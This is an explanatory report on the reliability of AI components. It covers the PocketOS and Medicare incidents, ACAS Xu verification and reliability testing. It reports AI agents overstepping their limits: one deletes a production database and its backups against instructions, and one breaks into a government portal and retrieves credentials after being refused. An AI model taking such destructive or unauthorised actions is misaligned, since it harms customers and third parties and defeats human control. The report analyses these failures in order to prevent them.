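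Behaviour that is correct in a test may cause damage when an agent acts on real systems. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes OpenAI's account of a security exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular had invented a target for the model to attack, but the target's name happened to match a real web address. The test environment should have been isolated from the internet but wasn't, so the model attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise. OpenAI stresses that the configuration did not reflect ordinary deployment.

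Language models can also invent facts. *General public of Australia*, part of the AI Incident Database's public collection of incident reports, lists an A$439,000 report on welfare compliance that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian employment department. In 2025, academics reportedly found that it cited works that did not exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte later acknowledged some use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. In a more serious case, ChatGPT reportedly introduced errors into a child protection report for a court in Victoria and downplayed the risk. The state's information commissioner ordered the child protection agency to stop using generative AI, according to MediaNama's *Australian Information Commissioner Halts GenAI Use for Child Protection Agency* (2024).

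A conventional database that holds no matching record returns nothing, and a clerk who doesn't know the answer can say so. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, compared chatbots' answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots attempted every question and rarely replied that they didn't know. The models tested included Claude 4.5 Haiku and ChatGPT-4o, so newer or larger ones may do better. Invented facts tend to go undetected for a long time, because a false reference looks like a real one until somebody tries to find the work.

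An agent can also exceed its task. It chooses its own steps and may respond to an obstacle with an action that nobody requested or expected. This happened in two of the best-documented incidents of 2026.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car hire firms, use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its AI agents was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

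PocketOS's founder describes the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent found that some login credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

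Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

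Railway eventually recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April. The deletion caused several days of disruption and a great deal of manual work, but not the permanent loss Crane had feared.

In its own version of events (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that the agent used an access key with power over the customer's whole account. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, and he writes that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Each company has a commercial reason to put the blame elsewhere.

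A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the same deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. If that delay had been in place on 24 April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion ten minutes after it happened, and the rental firms might never have heard about it.

A conventional script with the same key could have deleted the same volume, and engineers sometimes delete live databases by mistake. But a script deletes a volume only if somebody wrote that step into it, and it usually stops with an error message if its credentials don't match. Abdelwahab argues, based on one hosting company's impression rather than measurements, that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse.

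Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an act whether or not it matches the process that led to the act. Crane's report that the agent deleted the volume even though its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them is more useful evidence. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the systems the agent can reach.

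### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI wanted the model to answer from published statistics.

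After having difficulty getting the figures, the model gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the government agency Services Australia provides for people who study the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's statement, much of which IT-Online reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the service, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

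Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using documents that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the access on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
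| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of that inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Services Australia did not detect the access. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of earlier training. Kwon said the further four-week delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand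 more of the facts first.

Shorter delays appear possible. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, according to Kwon's testimony reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales state government about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

The direct harm seems to have been slight. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process individual claims. Most of the expense and disruption came from the response, which included a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and the loss of the portal. The week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000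 a day on reviewing its records for similar incidents.

However, the first descriptions of the incident understated its severity. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September and reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles had also described the models' contact with three other public bodies as apparently normal, but according to the later statement, the models had obtained internal configuration data from two of them. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact. An operator that judges severity from the first report may therefore respond too slowly.

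This incident happened during training. The model was not meant for release and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so the case doesn't show how often a released agent would do the same. But the portal was a live government service, and Services Australia had no part in the test.

A conventional program that downloads published tables would have stopped when the portal refused its request. A human researcher would probably have written to the agency or settled for less detailed figures, partly because breaking into a government system is a crime. The AI model continued despite the refusal and the law. A threat model for a public website should therefore include AI agents whose owners don't intend to attack it.

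### What the CrowdStrike outage had in common with these cases

Conventional software has caused far more damage than either of these agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a faulty file of detection rules, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

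CrowdStrike traced the fault, which did not involve a trained model, to new rules that referred to 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the program had never had to read that value. The new file made it try to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed. An ordinary application would probably just have closed, but CrowdStrike's program ran in the core of Windows with the operating system's own privileges, so the whole machine crashed.

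CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing it protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed again each time they restarted. A technician had to start each of those in a special mode and delete the file. If half of the affected machines needed 15 minutes each, the repairs took more than a million hours of technicians' time.

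An outage on this scale therefore requires a component with deep access to many machines, a change that reaches all of them at once, and a result that is slow to undo. It does not require AI or an attacker. The deletion at PocketOS also combined broad access with an action that was hard to reverse, but it affected only one company's customers. An AI component in CrowdStrike's position could do the same harm as CrowdStrike's software, however accurate it was.

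CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the exact mismatch that caused the crashes and check that their correction removed it, which is rarely possible when a trained model gives a wrong output. The crashes were also obvious, whereas a model that gave plausible but wrong outputs on 8.5 million machines might continue for weeks before anyone noticed.

Conventional failures can also be much smaller. In June 2026, Services Australia disclosed that it had sent around 140 people the wrong pensioner concession card because of a printing error, according to Cyber Daily's *Services Australia privacy incident saw pensioner concession cards sent to the wrong* (2026). Each card contained another person's details. On the evidence so far, the printing error exposed more personal information than OpenAI's model did at the same agency.

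### What incident records leave out

These cases do not show whether AI components fail more often than the programs and people they replace. That comparison would require a count of the AI decisions that went well, and no public record contains one. An incident database would list the same five harmful errors whether they occurred in 1,000 decisions, which would be alarming for many uses, or in a billion, which might be excellent.

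The entries also depend on someone noticing and reporting an error. AI companies currently decide whether to disclose incidents like the one at Medicare, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted recommendations that would make immediate reporting compulsory. But Infobae points out that the government's announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model counts as out of control.

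News coverage further distorts the picture by making AI look worse than conventional software. An agent that deletes a company's database attracts reporters from several countries, while a faulty script that does the same may get no attention. Unnoticed errors make AI look better than it is. If a model stops the pump 20 centimetres too early every night, the town may pay for extra electricity for years without anyone recording an incident.

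Individual entries can also be out of date or incomplete. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a record with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. The record is dated 27 April, the same day Crane announced that the data had been recovered. The AI Incident Database's record of the case does mention the recovery. A researcher who added up losses from the OECD record would count the recovered data as lost.

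OpenAI's review is a rare case in which the number of uneventful runs is at least roughly known. Information Age reports that the review covers "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. That is on the order of one affected organisation for every ten million runs. The true incident rate could be considerably higher, because the review was still going on in October, one organisation may have had several incidents, and many runs may have had no way to reach an outside system. Infobae reports that Anthropic told the same hearing it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

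Both companies examined their own records, and neither count covers a model that runs a pump or approves a payment. Operators who want a failure rate for their own component have to log all its decisions and check a sample of those nobody complained about.

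## What formal proof can show: a neural network in aircraft collision avoidance

Logs and samples show how an AI component behaved on the inputs it received. For some small neural networks, engineers can also prove how the network will behave on every input in a stated range, including inputs an attacker might choose. One of the most popular test cases for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid another aircraft.

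### From a 2 GB table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. The advisory depends on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

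The original design is conventional software. Engineers described how aircraft move and what the system should avoid, then used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to calculate a score for each advisory in each situation. The system stores these scores in a table and picks the advisory with the highest score. An engineer can look up which advisory the system would pick in any situation listed in the table.

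The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing entries where the scores change little, but it still holds five scores for each of 120 million input combinations and takes up over 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimates that existing aircraft computers would need a version under 120 MB. Newer computers have enough memory, but certifying them for aircraft is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore wanted a neural network mainly to save memory.

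The researchers trained the network to reproduce the table's five scores by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The usual measure of error worked badly, because the best and second-best advisories often have almost equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. With that measure, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Adding a heavier penalty for errors that could change the choice of advisory raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent.

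A single network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one network runs in any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) puts the memory for all 45 at about 3 MB.

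Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters with imperfect sensors. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters in which the advised turn reverses direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
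| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.451 | 65.1 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

The first set of networks had 25 per cent more near collisions than the table. This was partly because a penalty made the table's scores jump suddenly, and small networks reproduce such jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had conventional code add it back to the network's output. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final set had about as many near collisions as the table, and the remaining difference may be chance, but it still reversed its turns more often.

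A network that copies a table can occasionally improve on it. Between stored situations, the table uses the nearest entry, while the network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the networks raised the alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. But Julian and colleagues acknowledge that even millions of simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

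### How to prove something about every input

Neural network verification starts with a property, a statement about the network's output for every input in some region. A verification tool then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input in the region that makes the statement false.

Clavière and colleagues give a tiny network as an example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two internal nodes and one output, y:

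h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂ + 5)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − 8x₂ + 6)

y = −0.5h₁ + h₂ + 2

Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 2 gives an h₁ of 12, an h₂ of 0 and a y of −4, which tests only one input. An engineer can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers to prove that y is negative whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 1.9 and 2.1. Over that region, h₁ stays between 11.5 and 12.5, and the expression inside h₂ is never above −5.9, so h₂ is always 0. The output y therefore lies between −4.25 and −3.75, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

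If each input could be anything from 0 to 2, the property would be false, because inputs of 2 and 0 give an output of 12.5.

Ranges alone are sometimes too imprecise to settle whether a property holds. Suppose two nodes always hold the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Such a tool is sound, which means it never proves a false property. It may, however, fail to prove a true one, so it is incomplete.

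An exact tool can avoid this by handling the cases where each node outputs zero separately from those where it doesn't. With n nodes, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of these cases, and each ACAS Xu network in the version that Clavière and colleagues studied has 300 internal nodes. Exact tools rule out most combinations early, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of nodes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe the computation needed by Reluplex, an early exact tool that researchers tried on the ACAS Xu networks, as exponential in network size.

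### One advisory or a whole encounter

Much of this research has proved open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network. One such property is that the network will advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this doesn't rule out that the turn comes too late, or that a different advisory a second later undoes it.

A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time, as each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next inputs. In the pump example, "the tank never overflows" is a closed-loop property, whereas "the model outputs a stop command at 4.5 metres" is an open-loop one. For ACAS Xu, the closed-loop property of interest is that the aircraft never come too close. Proving it requires equations for how the aircraft move as well as an analysis of the networks.

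Clavière and colleagues tried to prove this by dividing every position and heading at which an intruder could first come within 8,000 feet into 198,764 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could be a second later and which advisories the networks could then give, and repeated these steps for up to 20 seconds. Both aircraft flew at the same altitude, at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second (about 770 and 660 km/h), and the intruder never turned.

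The calculation took about 12 days and proved that the system was safe for 90.3 per cent of the starting situations. The rest may be safe too, because the calculated ranges include places that the aircraft can't reach. Intruders approaching from ahead and to one side were the hardest cases, and the calculation proved only about 75 per cent of them safe.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from the collision instead. Their method combines backward reachability, which traces how the aircraft could have arrived at a collision, with state quantisation, which rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network sees them:

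1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion give this exactly.
3. Run the networks on every grid value that those earlier positions could round to. Discard the values for which the networks would have given a different advisory, since they couldn't have led to this collision.
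4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system hasn't yet begun to act.

If every set runs out of earlier positions, the rounded system can't have a near collision under the assumptions of the analysis. If a path leads all the way back, the researchers replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay produces a near collision, it is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, the researchers make the grid finer and search again.

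Rounding limits the inputs to a long but finite list, so the network can be checked by running it on each one instead of through a difficult analysis of the formulas inside it. The method therefore works on a network of any size or design, provided that the list is short enough to run in full.

The analysis assumed that the system had perfect sensors, that the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly and exactly, that both aircraft flew at constant speeds, and that the intruder flew in a straight line. Bak and Tran argue that a real system would have to cope with much more, but should at least be safe under these favourable conditions.

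The networks weren't. The search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four, with speeds in feet per second:

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still passed within about 310 feet of each other |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of an intruder coming from behind, and the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path |
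| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft began at different altitudes, and the networks kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds, when a collision still looked avoidable |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and a near collision followed |

The second case is the most worrying because the safety system itself caused the near collision. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, so a system that prevents many and causes a few will look good.

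The fourth case probably comes from how the network receives angles. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at both −180 and 180 degrees. When it drifts across that line, its direction hardly changes, but the network's input jumps from one end of the scale to the other.

Bak and Tran also used the method to prove that the rounded system had no near collisions when they considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft.

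Bak and Tran also compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average of 17 near collisions occurred in every 1.5 million simulated encounters, so simulation was enough to show that there was a problem. But in 150 million such encounters, there was no near collision in which the aircraft's own speed exceeded 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one simulated encounter in 21 million ended in a near collision.

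An attacker could also use the backward search. Bak and Tran have published their code, and someone who controlled a suitable aircraft could use it to look for an approach that defeats the networks. This is a reason to run the search, and correct any flaws it finds, before installing a system.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so it isn't known whether the original table would pass. Their method should also work on the table, which already rounds each situation to its nearest entry. The first counterexample might well recur with the table, since the likely cause is that the system begins to act too late. The fourth seems more specific to the networks, because a table can store the entries for −180 and 180 degrees without treating them as far apart. The table also had near collisions in Julian's simulations, although those simulations included sensor errors. Bak and Tran's results therefore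 show that the networks are unsafe in some conditions, but not that replacing the table made the aircraft less safe.

The networks also came from an early prototype. The industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published standards for ACAS Xu in 2020, and these counterexamples may not apply to a system built to them.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

A hybrid called a Safety Net uses a network for most situations and table entries for the rest. Engineers compare the network with the full table and store the table's advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system uses the stored advisory if there is one for the current situation and otherwise runs the network. The hybrid can match the table even with a poor network, although it will need more stored advisories.

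The first version of the hybrid, from 2021, divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, its developers used verification tools to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout, and they stored the table entries if the proof failed. They considered only aircraft without vertical separation, flying at one pair of speeds. The two best networks agreed with the table about 95 to 96 per cent of the time. A later analysis used the hybrid to work out a certification argument under the planned aviation standard AS6983.

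In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a larger study in which they ran the networks at every grid point instead of proving agreement over boxes. They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
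| Share of points where the network is right | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems match their tables at every grid point. Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and they gave an advisory in less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation.

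Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need. This overstates the memory saving, because their simplified systems cover far fewer situations. A plain list storing the right advisory for each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets need. The researchers estimate that storing the corrections more efficiently would reduce the climb and descent system to about 20 MiB. The hybrid could still be valuable for the full ACAS Xu, which would have around 1.2 billion grid points, compared with about 54,000 for each simplified turning network. The study doesn't show how many corrections a system of that size would need.

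The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, and the grid is coarse in places. The grid's largest distances are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 43,000 feet as if it were at 40,000. The 2021 version's guarantee was stronger in this respect because it covered everything inside each box.

The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. The new networks also learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. When sensor readings are uncertain, the original system averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. It can also combine the scores for several intruders. A Safety Net without scores would need another way to handle both cases.

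Finally, the comparison assumes that the table is correct. If the table would turn an aircraft into an intruder's path, the Safety Net will do the same. Matching the table is an open-loop property at each grid point, so showing that the aircraft avoid each other would still require a closed-loop analysis.

Within these limits, the comparison protects against data poisoning. If someone tampered with the networks' training, the comparison would find every grid point where the result was wrong and store a correction. The defender must then protect the table, the comparison program and the finished files, which is a more familiar task than inspecting a network's parameters. The comparison does not protect against forged sensor data, because an attacker who broadcasts a false position for the intruder can mislead the table, the networks and the hybrid.

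### Why larger models are harder to verify

Checking every grid point is possible for ACAS Xu because it has only seven inputs. A camera image has far more. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A language model that receives ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs, and real documents are much longer.

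ACAS Xu also had a table that listed the right answer for each situation, but no such table exists for a model that detects runways in camera images. Clavière and colleagues point out that engineers usually define what a network should do through a set of examples, which leaves its intended behaviour on other inputs unspecified.

Engineers can still state a weaker property, called local robustness, which means that changes smaller than a set limit to a particular image don't change the model's answer. A proof would rule out adversarial inputs within that limit. But if the model's answer for the original image is wrong, the proof would show only that it gives the same wrong answer for similar images. A small change is hard to define for language, since adding the word "not" to a shift note can reverse its meaning.

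Network size is a further obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 11,000 to 13,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Verification tools have no fixed size limit, because the difficulty also depends on the property and on how large a region it covers. Exact tools become too slow as networks grow, and faster tools that track ranges more often fail to determine whether a property holds. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of tools for collision avoidance networks, which concluded that none was both complete and able to handle large networks. Running the model on every rounded input avoids the size problem, but this is infeasible for images and text because there are too many possible inputs.

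The pump model is much closer to ACAS Xu. If it used five inputs and engineers rounded each to one of 50 values, there would be about 312 million combinations. At the speed of Christensen's slower system, a workstation could check them all in about four hours. The utility has no table of ideal decisions to compare the model's decisions with, but it could check that the model always stops the pump when the tank reading is above 4.8 metres. If the pump's software rounded inputs the same way in operation, passing this check would prove that the model follows the rule for every reading it could receive, but not that the readings were accurate.

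## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Engineers can prove little about most AI components, so they have to rely mainly on tests. Suppose they test the pump model on 300 situations, picked at random from those it will meet in service, and it handles all of them correctly. It may still fail sometimes, because a model that fails in one situation out of 1,000 would pass such a test about three times in four.

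A test without failures does limit how high the failure probability can plausibly be. If a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which leaves

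p ≈ 3/n

After 300 successes, the bound is therefore 1 per cent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95 per cent confidence means that if the failure probability were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the component meets the bound. That probability would also depend on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

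Stricter targets need far more trials. Suppose an automatic shutdown must fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate this. If they could stage a demand every hour, the test would take about three and a half years. A controller that may fail only once in a billion hours would need 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or some 342,000 years. Running 1,000 identical copies side by side would still take 342 years. If the shutdown failed once during testing, it would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

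### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The standard has one scale for functions that act only on demand, such as a shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing that the 3/n bound requires to reach each level:

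| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures in continuous operation | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 per million hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 per million to 1 per 10 million hours | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million hours | 3,420 years |
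| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per billion hours | 34,200 years |

The shutdown's target of one failure in 10,000 demands is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The controller's target of one failure per billion hours is at the strictest end of SIL 4.

A short operating history can't show that a continuously operating component meets even SIL 1. Two years without a failure give an upper bound of about one failure per 5,800 hours, which is 17 times the maximum rate for SIL 1. The levels apply to the whole safety function and count only its dangerous failures. A good test record also isn't enough to earn a level, because the standard has requirements for how engineers develop the system.

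### Why more testing didn't help conventional software either

The difficulty is much older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it has run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours is

t/(t + s)

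A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An even chance of a billion further hours requires a billion hours of perfect operation first. A strong prior belief in the program reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours until the first failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

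Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that only just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it first failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

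They found an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is only 1.3 years. Small trained models like the pump model can run thousands of times a second, but engineers would soon run out of realistic test cases for it. Two years of readings taken every minute contain about a million situations, and most of them closely resemble the one a minute earlier. A simulator could generate more, but the result would depend on how accurately it represented the well, the tank and the town.

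Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair may also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of an experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight computer's target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

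Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a reliability target. Engineers can't assume that the programs fail independently, since a difficult input may cause all of them to fail, and measuring how often they fail together would take just as much testing.

These arguments are about extremely low failure rates, so they don't rule out more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British government's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can put a meaningful number on software reliability in at least one kind of case, though probably not in all. It warns that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. The shutdown with 30,000 staged demands shows that testing can bring a fairly strict target within reach if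 trials are quick and realistic.

### Why people accept conventional software anyway

Regulators have approved critical software without statistical proof of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini quote the civil aviation guidance of the time, which relied on good practice and documentation instead of a numerical limit on software errors because no available method could give a trustworthy figure. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although Brian Perry, its head of avionics, admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the aircraft's software. British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, never allowed a safety analysis to assume that critical software failed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from other protection.

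Several kinds of evidence other than testing support trust in conventional software. A trained model weakens most of them:

| Evidence | With written rules | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | Engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out | Engineers can document the data and the training, but usually can't point to the part of the model that meets a requirement |
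| Review | A second engineer reads the program | A second engineer can read the training program, but the model's parameters don't reveal what it will do |
| Simplicity | The pump's rule has a few thresholds | The pump model may have thousands of parameters |
| Small changes | A new threshold leaves the other rules as they were | Retraining may change the response to any input |
| Proof | Engineers can check a program against an exact specification | Engineers can prove some properties of small networks, such as those for collision avoidance |

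None of this evidence is conclusive for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A perfect record over ten projects therefore leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. A proof may also contain a mistake, or the specification may not match the real plant.

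The loss of these grounds still matters because it puts more weight on testing. Zhao and colleagues argue that machine learning in general rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance, so evidence from operation becomes more important.

### Combining tests with prior evidence

Engineers can use Bayesian inference to include what they know before the test. They start with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and update it as results come in. However, they rarely know enough to justify a complete distribution. If they choose one for mathematical convenience, it may contain optimistic assumptions that nobody intended, and those assumptions can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

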